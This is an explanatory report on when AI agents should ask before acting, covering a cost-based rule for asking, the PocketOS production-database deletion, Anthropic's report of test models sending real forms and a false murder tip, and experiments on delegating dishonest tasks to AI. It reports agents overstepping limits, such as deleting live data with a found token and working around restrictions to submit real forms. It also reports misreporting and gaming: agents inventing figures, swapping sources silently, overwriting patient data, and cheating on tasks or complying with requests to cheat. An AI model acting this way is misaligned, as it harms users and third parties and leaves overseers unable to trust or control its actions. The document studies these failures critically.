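Some agents that had trouble reading their source material have hidden the problem instead of asking about it or reporting it. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave 16 work tasks to 48 freelancers and four agent set-ups, and recorded every step. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it entered plausible made-up figures without mentioning the problem. In another, an agent had trouble reading the company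 reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead.

The agents worked about 88 per cent faster than people and cost over 90 per cent less, but they succeeded much less often. People tended to reread the instructions during long tasks, which may have stopped them from acting on false assumptions. Current models read images much better than these agents did, so they would probably have less trouble with the bills. The invented figures matter more than the failure to read the bills, because people are more likely to question a blank column in a spreadsheet than one full of plausible numbers.

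### A rule for when to ask

An agent that asked about everything would be of little use, so it needs some way to decide. Suppose its best guess has a probability p of being wrong, a wrong guess would cost L, and asking costs c, including the requester's time and the delay. Acting on the guess then costs p × L on average. Asking costs c, provided the answer is right and the agent follows it. The agent should therefore ask when

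p × L > c.

Decision theorists have studied comparisons like this since the 1950s under the name "value of information". The rule is the same as the earlier test for a checking step if we assume that asking always catches the mistake.

Suppose asking the finance director takes ten minutes and costs $15, and the agent has a 10 per cent chance of misreading "old". If a mistake means that someone spends a few minutes restoring accounts, at a cost of $20, guessing costs $2 on average, so the agent should go ahead. If a mistake destroys evidence and costs $50,000, guessing costs $5,000 on average, so the agent should ask.

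The agent should ask whenever p is greater than c/L. This threshold is 75 per cent for the $20 mistake and 0.03 per cent for the $50,000 one, so even an agent that was 99.9 per cent sure should ask before risking the $50,000 mistake. Most actions are probably closer to the $20 case. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions in a large sample from its customers' agents were irreversible.

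### Where the rule fails

The agent has to estimate p, the probability that it has misread the request, and an agent that has thought of only one reading will put p close to zero. If it estimates p at 0.01 per cent, it will expect the $50,000 mistake to cost $5 on average, which is less than the $15 cost of asking, so it goes ahead. The GPT models in the study by Trinh and colleagues mostly failed in this way. Overestimating p does less harm, because each needless question costs only $15.

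The agent may also not know L, the loss from a mistake, because a command that deletes worthless accounts looks exactly like one that deletes evidence. If it knows how often such commands turn out to be disastrous, it can use an average. Suppose a wrong deletion would cost $50,000 in one case out of 200 and $20 in the rest. The average loss is then about $270, so a 10 per cent chance of a mistake means an expected loss of $27, which is more than the $15 cost of a question. The agent should therefore ask every time, although the question would not be justified in 199 of the 200 cases. To work this out, the agent needs the organisation's records of past mistakes, or else a person has to set the rule for it.

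Even a good question fails if the requester doesn't know the answer. The earlier test for a checking step allows for this by multiplying p × L by q, the chance of catching the mistake. The finance director had never heard of the lawsuit, so q was zero for that mistake. The agent would have had to ask the legal department, or ask the director who else should see the list. In the Ambig-SWE experiment, the Deepseek model wasted questions on programming details that the person reporting the fault was unlikely to know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) separately studies which questions users can answer and which missing information matters most.

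The cost c can also vary, because one person may supervise several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that share one person, who answers at most one question at a time. Each question can delay the others, so the best choice for one agent depends on what the rest are waiting for. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, since the answer can arrive while it works.

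Agents in the model can also search the records, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is an even chance that the records hold the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the chance of success is 25 per cent for the first search, 17 per cent after one failure and 10 per cent after two. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took account of how tasks delay one another cost 18 to 31 per cent less on average than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that people always answer correctly and that the agents know all the probabilities.

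### Why training may favour guessing

Developers train and test agents largely on tasks with complete instructions and an automatic check of the result. Suppose a task checked this way is missing a detail, the agent has nobody to ask, and a guess has a 10 per cent chance of being correct. If a correct result earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and stopping to report the missing detail earns none. An agent trained on enough tasks like this could learn to always guess. Trinh and colleagues add that a lucky guess scores the same as a correct answer that the agent confirmed. Wang, Shao and colleagues suspect that the invented bill figures similarly result from training that rewards an agent for producing any output at all. Neither study tested this explanation by training one model with such rewards and another without them.

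There is better evidence that training can make agents ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 points for each question that addressed a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also earned points at the end for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database queries alone also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, so it had learned something more general than which database terms to ask about.

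Based only on the points for each question, this scheme makes a question worth asking when it has more than a one in four chance of addressing a real gap. The threshold is the same whether a mistake would cost $20 or $50,000. That is reasonable in a benchmark where any unaddressed gap makes the task fail, but an agent at work would also need to learn about the stakes.

*Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) describes another attempt, ClarifyCoder, a programming model trained to ask about ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete problems. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Such training may explain part of the rise in HiL-Bench scores during 2026, though scores might have risen anyway as models became more capable.

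Instructing an agent to ask questions is easier than training it to, but less reliable. The same encouragement improved Claude Sonnet 4's judgement, made Llama ask almost indiscriminately, and had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder. An organisation that adds "ask if anything is unclear" to an agent's instructions should test the result on a few requests with known gaps and a few without any.

### The genie coefficient

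An agent can also go wrong on a request that a sensible person would follow without needing to ask questions. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't need to tell the friend not to take a stranger's cup. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose measuring how far an agent's actions differ from what the requester meant. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, and refers to the genies of folklore who grant wishes exactly as worded.

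Raghavan and Schneier (2026) distinguish two kinds of drift in *AIs as Modern Genies*. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas's wish, delivers something the requester never wanted. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the person's phone number. A "golem" genie delivers the right thing but does damage on the way, for example by breaking into an airline's booking system to get a seat on a full flight. They give a reported case of the second kind, in which an agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's bookings. Ordinary errors, such as fetching the wrong quarter's sales figures, don't count as drift.

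To measure this, testers would put the agent in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools it could misuse and tempting shortcuts. Some of the tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. People would judge whether the agent did what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. Testers would score the two kinds of drift separately and together, and repeat the tests with different limits on the agent's freedom to see which limits work. They would also have to check that the agent did the job, since otherwise it could get a perfect score by refusing or asking endless questions.

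The essays make a proposal and report no scores. Clarification benchmarks already score part of whether a system does what its user meant, so Schneier's claim in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) that nothing yet scores this is a little too strong. But those benchmarks have a written answer for every gap in a request, whereas the genie coefficient depends on what a reasonable person would think. People may disagree about that, as commanders and their officers often did about the intent of an order.

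Schneier and Raghavan would also weight each failure by the harm it would cause, which none of the benchmark scores above do. Suppose that, in a thousand tasks each, one agent makes ten $20 mistakes and another makes a single $50,000 mistake. The second agent does 250 times as much damage, but a simple count of mistakes would rate it ten times better.

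## A deleted database and real web forms: agents that did not stop to ask

PocketOS is a small company that makes the software car rental businesses use to run their operations. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent mistakenly deleted its entire production database, which held the live data its customers relied on, and the backups stored alongside it, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The deletion took PocketOS offline, but its hosting company recovered the data. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had sent forms to real websites during tests, including a false tip about a murder, and that the forms could not be unsent.

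### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, was using Cursor, a programming tool whose agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes without touching customers' data, when its login details didn't match the ones the system expected. According to Crane's account, as retold in The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or storage disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held the production data and the recent backups.

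To delete it, the agent used a token it had found on the user's computer. A token is a long password that lets a program act on someone's behalf. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reproduces the command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It is a single request to delete a volume identified only by a string of letters and digits, with no mention of staging or production. The agent had apparently assumed that the deletion would not reach live data. Railway's programming interface (API), which lets software give Railway instructions, checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume at once.

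The deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would hardly have had time to read the command. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in a public list of AI incidents, reports that a 30-hour outage followed.

An engineer doing the same job would have had several occasions to pause.

| What the agent did | What an engineer would probably have done |
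|---|---|
| Hit a credential mismatch in staging | Asked a colleague for the right login, or left staging broken for the afternoon |
| Settled on deleting a volume as the fix | Wondered why a login problem called for deleting anything |
| Picked up a token it found on the computer | Asked what the token was for and what else it could do |
| Sent a delete command for a volume known by its number | Looked up the number to see what was on the disk |

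Any of these pauses might have been enough, and a clarifying question at the second would have taken Crane a few seconds to answer. But engineers also delete production systems by accident, and tired ones skip checks. Railway had built protections against such accidents before the PocketOS incident. On its dashboard, the website where people usually manage their systems, only an administrator could delete a volume, after a second login check if the account had one set up. The administrator could also review the change in a list before applying it. An engineer whose script called the API directly would have bypassed these protections, as the agent did.

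### What Crane, the agent and Railway each said

Crane is the best source for what the agent was supposed to be doing and what PocketOS lost. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that, in a public post, Crane blamed a single bad command less than "systemic failures" at the companies involved. TechSpot puts some of the responsibility on PocketOS for running the agent against live infrastructure instead of confining it to a test environment. Crane would presumably reply that PocketOS thought the agent was confined, since the company hadn't realised that the token gave access to production.

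Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the disk, and published the answer under a headline saying that the agent had confessed in writing. The answer is weak evidence of the cause, and The Verge warned readers to be wary of details that came from the chatbot. When a language model explains an earlier action, it writes new text based on the conversation so far. It can list its commands accurately because they are in the conversation, but it has no record of why it chose them, apart from any reasoning it wrote down at the time. An angry question also makes an apology more likely. A confession to having guessed would fit the facts, but the model might have written much the same confession whatever had gone wrong. A better way to find the cause would be to run the agent many times in a copy of the same situation, changing one detail each round, such as whether the volume's name includes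 "production", and count how often it still deletes the disk.

Railway's account is the strongest on the command and the token because Railway could see what reached its own systems. Abdelwahab admits that Railway made a mistake too. The company offers tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within it, but this token gave access to everything in the account. The process for creating tokens had made the broadest kind the easiest to get. If the token had been limited to staging, Railway would have refused the command regardless of the agent's misjudgment.

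Abdelwahab also uses the incident to recommend Railway's own tools for agents. Abdelwahab's claim that one of them makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is overstated. That tool gives agents a fixed set of commands and short-lived tokens, but an agent can still use a permitted command on the wrong disk.

Crane reported that the agent had deleted the backups, but Abdelwahab says that the deletion made them look unavailable on the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters such as hardware failure. Railway restored the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. The OECD summary lists "significant data loss", perhaps because its sources wrote before the recovery was complete. Either way, one mistaken command could leave PocketOS unable to reach its backups, and it had to wait for its hosting company to restore the data.

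### How Railway's 48-hour delay works

If someone had deleted the same volume on the dashboard, they would have had two days to change their mind. According to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Railway's software marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. If someone cancels before then, the software removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise it permanently destroys the data. If the process breaks down during the wait, the software cancels the deletion and reports the fault.

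Until the week of the PocketOS incident, Railway's API had no such delay because other programs had relied for years on commands taking effect immediately. After the incident, Railway changed the API so that every deletion waits 48 hours, and it also delayed the deletion of backups.

This repair doesn't depend on improving the agent's judgment. To follow the rule for when to ask, an agent has to recognize that it may be wrong, and the PocketOS agent gave no sign of this. A delay built into the hosting service applies to the agent's mistakes regardless of its confidence, and to an engineer's mistakes too. It works much like the wait for Saturday in the customer accounts case.

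### What a delay is worth

Let L be the loss from a mistaken deletion and d the probability that someone notices it while they can still cancel. Without a delay, a mistaken deletion costs L. With one, the expected loss falls to

(1 − d) × L,

so the delay saves d × L, less the cost of waiting. Suppose that losing a database costs $50,000 and that someone notices within 48 hours nine times out of ten. The expected loss from a mistaken deletion falls from $50,000 to $5,000.

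The waiting applies to every deletion, though, including all the correct ones. Let p be the share of deletions that are mistakes and w the cost of holding one deletion for 48 hours. The delay is worthwhile when

p × d × L > w.

The earlier test for a checking step also works here if the chance that a checker catches the mistake is replaced by the chance that someone notices it in time. If one deletion in 500 is a mistake, the delay saves an average of $90 per deletion. Keeping an unwanted disk for two more days will usually cost much less than that, and it takes nobody's time. Checking each deletion by hand would have to take only a few minutes to cost as little.

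Most of the uncertainty is in d, which depends on how quickly a mistake makes itself felt. As a rough model, suppose that the chance of someone noticing is the same in every hour and that it takes them m hours on average. Then

d = 1 − e^(−48/m).

If people take 12 hours on average to notice a mistake, a 48-hour window catches 98 per cent of mistakes. If they take three days, it catches 49 per cent, and if they take a month, 6 per cent. The loss of PocketOS's live database was obvious almost at once, because its customers' systems stopped working. If an agent deleted old invoices that nobody opens until the annual audit, the loss would go unnoticed until long after the window had closed. The finance director took three days to reconsider, so a 48-hour delay would have ended about a day too soon.

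A longer window is the simplest way to raise d. Another is to make the data unavailable immediately but keep it until the window closes, so that anyone who still needs it will complain in time. This causes an outage whenever the deletion was a mistake. Keeping the data available until the window closes avoids the outage, but then the warning email is the only sign of the coming deletion. Administrators whose agents delete hundreds of test disks a week may stop reading those emails, much as some doctors seem to dismiss warnings once they see too many.

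A mistake costs money even when someone catches it. If r is the cost of the interruption and the repair, the expected loss with a delay is (1 − d) × L + d × r. With r at $2,000, the expected loss in the example rises from $5,000 to $6,800. PocketOS eventually recovered its data but was down for 30 hours, and much of its loss may have come from that downtime because its customers had cars to hand over. An undo button would probably have cut the outage to minutes.

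Some deletions shouldn't wait. If a company accidentally publishes its customers' addresses, two more days of exposure could do far more harm than a mistaken deletion. A service therefore needs a faster way to delete data in urgent cases, but agents should not be able to use it. Otherwise, an agent trying to finish a clean-up job may treat "scheduled for deletion" as an unfinished task and look for the command that completes it.

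Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions are irreversible. If that is roughly right, delaying only those would affect few actions, but it is difficult to tell which they are. The same deletion could be undone on Railway's dashboard but not when made through its API.

A delay can't undo an action that has already affected someone outside the system. Software can hold an email for a minute before sending it, but once the recipient has read it, the sender can only issue a correction. The same goes for a published password, or a form that someone in another organisation has started to process.

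### The forms that Claude sent

Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 covers mistakes that Claude models made on real websites, mostly during tests. In some of these tests, the company had given the models live internet access to see how they handled realistic tasks. In three cases, a model submitted forms that nobody at Anthropic had meant it to send.

In one test, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that when the copy failed to open or the model accidentally closed it, the model went to the government's own website and submitted the real form. It did this several times in the same evaluation. A person would have understood that the word "practice" mattered more than the rest of the instruction, and that without the practice copy the only thing left to do was report the problem. Anthropic calls most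 of the behaviour in its report "persistence". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of the term as cases where Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

Anthropic did not name the agency. The State Department separately confirmed that an Anthropic model had sent it 20 temporary visa applications, none of which the department had processed. It isn't certain that these were the practice-form cases. Reports differ on when most of them arrived. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* dates one to May and the other 19 to August 2026, while PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 in August 2025. If August 2026 is correct, the model sent those 19 after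 July, when Anthropic started searching its records for incidents like this.

In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to fill in forms and stop before the final submission. Search Engine Journal reports that it submitted several by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. People make this mistake too, since some websites show a summary to approve after the user presses the button and others send the form immediately. The instruction was clear, but the model seems to have relied on a checkpoint that those websites didn't have. Asking the testers for clarification would have helped only if they knew how each site worked. A safer instruction would have been to stop before pressing any button that might send the form.

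The false tip came from a third test, in which Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carry them out. On 18 July, it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings, and filled in the tip form for a real case. The message began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed that the sender had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. The message asked the police to get in touch, but the model had left the name and contact details blank.

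The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the instructions for this test from Anthropic's report. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything "destructive", but they "did not rule out form submissions". Most people would know not to invent a witness statement in a murder case without being told, and might well have considered it "destructive" anyway. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that Claude had probably been producing example content without trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible, because the task was to invent things to do on a page, and the obvious thing to do on this page was to send a tip. The test's designers had also removed a chance for someone to object, because a program selected the websites at random. A tester choosing them by hand would probably have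 left out a police site.

### What protected the police

Nobody read the tip. The police received it as an email that went into a spam folder, according to UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*. The department also requires a person to review tips before they go on for investigation, as Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* explains, so software alone couldn't have sent detectives after the invented suspect.

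Only the spam filter caught the message in this case. The police haven't explained why, and it may have been luck. Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii*, a Czech account of the incident, lists the usual defences for public forms, including puzzles meant to be hard for software, limits on how many forms one sender can submit, and hidden fields that people don't see but simple programs fill in. These defences mostly detect signs that the sender is a machine. They are less effective against a single message in ordinary English that refers to a street named on the page.

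If the filter had missed the tip, the person reviewing it could have compared it with the case page and seen that there was no description for anyone to match. A reviewer can do this because they work for the police and know the case, whereas a filter can only compare a message with what messages usually look like. Even without that check, the missing contact details would have made the tip hard to follow up. But a better-written false tip, with a plausible description and a made-up name, might have taken up several days of a detective's time.

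Both protections burden the police and the public. A filter strict enough to stop invented tips will occasionally hide one from a real witness, and nobody will notice because nobody reads the filtered tips. Human review takes time. Suppose an office receives 20 tips a day and spends 15 minutes on each, or five hours in total. If agents send another 200 a day and the filter stops 90 per cent of them, the remaining 20 double the work to ten hours. The office does this extra work because the senders did not take a few seconds to stop and ask.

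The visa applications did no harm. UA.News, citing The New York Times, reports that they were incomplete and that the State Department hadn't processed any of them. In many official procedures, nothing happens to an application until an official picks it up, which provides a safeguard. An agency that also automated its side, with software accepting and acting on each form immediately, would lose that safeguard without intending to.

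### Seventy-two days before anyone noticed

Because of the spam filter, the police also did not learn of the incident until Anthropic told them. According to the police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the department nine days later, on 7 October. The police called this "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic stopped the automated test when it found the tip, so the test could apparently have kept running until then.

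The order of Anthropic's review explains part of the delay. PJ Media quotes the company as saying that it began with tests in which models deliberately attack computer systems, and only later moved to ordinary tasks and less serious incidents. Starting with the most dangerous tests was sensible, but it meant that nobody was looking at a routine test on random websites, where nothing suggested trouble to the model or the people running it.

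A 48-hour hold on outgoing forms wouldn't have helped by itself. With nobody reading the transcripts, d would have been close to zero, and the tip would have gone to the police on 20 July instead of 18 July. The default action when the hold ends matters more here. Railway's software deletes the data if nobody objects, which suits a service whose customers usually mean what they ask for. A test doesn't need to deliver anything, so its software could discard every form unless someone chose to send it. According to Centrum.cz, Google's approach to browsing agents has a similar default: the user must confirm before the agent sends a message or a form. In everyday use, that confirmation protects the recipient only if the user reads what they are confirming.

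Anthropic has since taken some tests offline and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring works. Its new detection measures blocked every case in the report when it tested them. That is a minimum requirement, because the company already knew what those cases looked like, and it is little evidence that the measures would catch kinds of mistakes nobody has found yet. The White House's new AI task force responded to the report by telling companies to disclose such incidents immediately, although PJ Media points out that the task force specified no penalty for failing to do so.

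According to Search Engine Journal, the report does not measure how often other companies' agents do this, and it announces no change to web access in Anthropic's products. Customers' agents can still fill in public forms, usually for good reasons, and the offices that receive those forms have no transcript to consult. An office could ask senders to declare when software has filled in a form and to name a person who can answer questions about it. Anonymous tip lines can't ask for a name without putting off some witnesses, so they will have to keep paying people to read the tips.

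## Vague goals and dishonest results: an experiment on delegation

The designers of Claude's web tests didn't want anyone to send the police a false tip, but other requesters may leave a goal vague because stating it plainly would mean asking for something dishonest. A sales director who tells staff to "do what it takes to hit the December target" can later deny having wanted them to backdate January's orders. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what people ask for when they can delegate a task that gives them a chance to cheat, and whether human assistants and machines comply.

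### Three ways to instruct a machine

Most of the experiments used a die-roll task. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported each number and earned one US cent per point reported. The rolls always added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote rules stating which number to report for each of the six possible rolls. Others chose the program's training data from honest reports, reports that were sometimes too high, and reports that were always six. The rest set a seven-step dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program turned the dial setting into a target total between 35 and 60, then changed reports at random until they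 added up to it.

| Who reported, and how | Share who were honest | What a cheat had to do |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% | Report a false number |
| A program following rules | About 75% | Write down the false number for each roll |
| A program trained on examples | About 50% | Choose a set of dishonest reports |
| A program with a dial | About 15% | Move the dial towards "profit" |

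A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, whichever method they were offered, and they cheated about as often as the people who were given no choice.

Many people did use the dial to cheat, but the share who were honest does not show this on its own. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would have been "honest" 14 per cent of the time, almost exactly the share the researchers found. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* also reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial turned it all the way to profit, two to three times as many as random choice would produce.

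### What the dial lets people avoid

Köbis and colleagues think that people hold back from cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. A vague goal makes it easier for them to cheat without seeing themselves that way, since they never have to say what the machine should do. But the three methods also differed in other ways. For example, writing six false rules takes more effort than moving a dial.

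Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, therefore gave all 788 participants a dial. Half could try each setting and see exactly what the program would report, but this had no significant effect on their choices. Changing the labels to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" did have a significant effect, cutting the share who chose the most dishonest setting from 31 to 20 per cent and raising the share who chose the honest one from 11 to 30 per cent.

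Not knowing what the program would do therefore doesn't explain why people cheated. The word "profit" may have let them avoid calling their choice cheating. Some may also have thought that any setting the researchers offered must be allowed, until they saw from the new label that it wasn't. An employee whose firm supplies a "maximise revenue" setting could reason the same way.

This matters for the wording of clarifying questions. An agent with the sales director's request could ask, "Should I enter the January orders under December?" or "Should I misstate the date of the January orders?" Both questions make the director choose. The experiments did not test whether people respond to questions as they did to labels, but if they do, the second question is more likely to change the director's answer.

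In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, co-lead author Zoe Rahwan points out that a log may show that someone told an AI system to maximise profit, but not whether they meant it as an innocent goal or a veiled order to cheat.

### Requests in plain language

People usually instruct a language model in ordinary sentences, as they would a colleague. In the next set of experiments, 390 people each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a chatbot. They reported that about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, roughly the same share as with written rules. They did not request significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

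The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 requesters wanted a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and a machine to declare 82.9 per cent. The difference was statistically significant but small, and outside readers who compared the instructions didn't notice any difference.

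People don't seem to become much more dishonest just because their assistant is a machine. The large increase in dishonesty came when people used the dial, which the experiments didn't test with human assistants. The sales director's staff have in effect received the same kind of instruction, so vague goals might encourage just as much dishonesty when people delegate to other people.

Requesters can also avoid telling an agent to cheat by choosing one that will cheat anyway. In another experiment, people chose agents based on their past reports and preferred dishonest ones, whether human or machine. They were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

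### How human agents and GPT-4 responded

Köbis and colleagues then recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and 869 to carry out the tax instructions. Participants in the die-roll task could earn five cents for each report that matched the requester's expectation, up to 50 cents, so refusing to cheat cost them money. The researchers gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4. Both the people and GPT-4 nearly always followed honest instructions, but they differed when the requester wanted as much cheating as possible, as in "please cheat for the maximum".

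| Response to requests for full cheating | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll: reported all sixes | 42% | 93% |
| Tax: declared no income | 26% | 61% |
| Tax: declared part of the income | 39% | 4% |
| Tax: declared all the income | 35% | 35% |

In the tax task, GPT-4 declared the full income as often as people did. The gap came from people who declared part of it. They did a milder version of what the requester wanted rather than obeying or refusing outright, like the database administrator who offered to archive the accounts instead of deleting them.

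Some human agents may have misread the request rather than resisted it. They saw only the written instruction, while the researchers classified it by the requester's stated intention. But GPT-4 worked from the same text, and the gap remained when independent readers classified the instructions. Misreading therefore probably explains little of the gap.

The experiments suggest that delegation can increase dishonesty in two separate ways. A vague goal makes people more willing to request dishonesty, and replacing a human agent with a compliant machine makes the agent more likely to carry out such requests, even if the requests themselves stay the same. Out of every 100 requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, human agents would have carried out 42 and GPT-4 would have carried out 93. Better labels might reduce the number of these requests, but they would not make the agent less likely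 to carry out the rest.

### Messages that reduced cheating

The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Without any added warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and GPT-4 and the other two with 98 per cent. (GPT-4's figure differs from the earlier 93 per cent because this test used only the instructions written for machines and sampled the answers differently.)

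They then added a warning, called a guardrail, either to the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, or to the end of the requester's message.

| Message | Position | Die-roll task | Tax task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity | System prompt | Only GPT-4 usually honest | Less cheating |
| | End of request | Only GPT-4 usually honest | Usually honest, except Llama |
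| Inaccurate reporting is dishonest | System prompt | Only GPT-4 usually honest | No significant effect |
| | End of request | Only GPT-4 usually honest | Usually honest, except Llama |
| Misreporting is not permitted under any circumstances | System prompt | Only GPT-4 usually honest | Less cheating |
| | End of request | All four usually honest | Largest reduction in cheating |

An explicit ban at the end of the request worked best. In the die-roll task, it multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.008. Starting from the four models' average of 93 per cent, that implies a compliance rate of about 10 per cent, although the models differed. In the tax task, it multiplied the odds by 0.06.

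An employer could have software automatically add a ban on cheating to its staff's requests, as the experiment did, since someone who wants a model to cheat won't add one. The harder problem is that the experiment's ban named the particular kind of cheating. A sales department would need one ban for backdated orders and another for invented customers, and it could not list every trick in advance.

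### Refusal in newer models

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are out of date. Nobody seems to have repeated the die-roll or tax tasks on current models, but researchers have run related tests, and the results vary widely.

Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, told 16 models to protect a fictional company's profits and obey its chief executive. The chief executive had injured an employee who had found evidence of fraud, and ordered the model to delete the employee's messages, including a call for help. Each model was tested ten times. Four never complied, two complied five times, and ten complied at least seven times. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all ten times, although it had nearly always agreed to cheat at dice, which suggests that a model that refuses to cover up a violent crime may still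 falsify a small report.

In other tests, nobody asks for anything dishonest. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a target they couldn't reach honestly. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax M2.7 decided that 25 other patients' lab results were probably typing errors and overwrote them with qualifying values. Across 40 such scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 never broke the rules, GPT-5.5 did so in 21 per cent of its runs and Grok 4.20 in 63 per cent.

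Each scenario had a version that demanded the result and a softer one that only described its benefits. In 50 pairs the agent broke the rules only when the prompt demanded the result, and in 30 only when the prompt was softer. The softer wording didn't make agents less honest overall. But agents often broke the rules with it too, so a requester can get a dishonest result without ordering one or even wanting one.

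The differences between models persist in the most recent tests. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026) set coding tasks that an agent could finish only by cheating, and reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs and told the user about the problem in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants and found a gap of 46 percentage points between the most and least compliant with a regulation. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply.

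Few of these tests include people for comparison, but *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) compares how people and agents chose material for a piece of work. Both groups broke copyright about equally often under neutral instructions. When both were told to respect intellectual property, the agents were much more likely than the people to use protected material.

### Do small stakes say anything about firms?

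In the Max Planck interview, Rahwan says the die-roll task and the tax game both predict behaviour outside the laboratory, although cheating on die rolls earned a participant 25 cents at most and seems far removed from falsifying a company's accounts. People who inflate die rolls are also more likely to dodge fares or use deceptive sales practices, and behaviour in the tax game predicts whether people comply with real taxes.

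This is a good reason to take the direction of the results seriously, but it doesn't justify applying the percentages to firms. A sales director has more to gain than a participant and more to lose. The human refusal rate is particularly hard to generalize. The human agents in the die-roll task gave up at most 50 cents by refusing, whereas an employee may lose a job, so employees might refuse less often. But an employee who falsifies accounts can go to prison, which might make refusal more common.

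Köbis and colleagues also point to cases in business. A ride-hailing company's software, set to maximise profit, urged drivers to move in order to create an artificial shortage and raise prices. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which promised landlords "every possible opportunity to increase price" through its rent-setting software, over an alleged price-fixing scheme. These cases show that profit goals can produce such results at scale, but they don't show how often this happens or whether the people who set the goals wanted it.

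### Subordinates' refusal as a limit on unlawful orders

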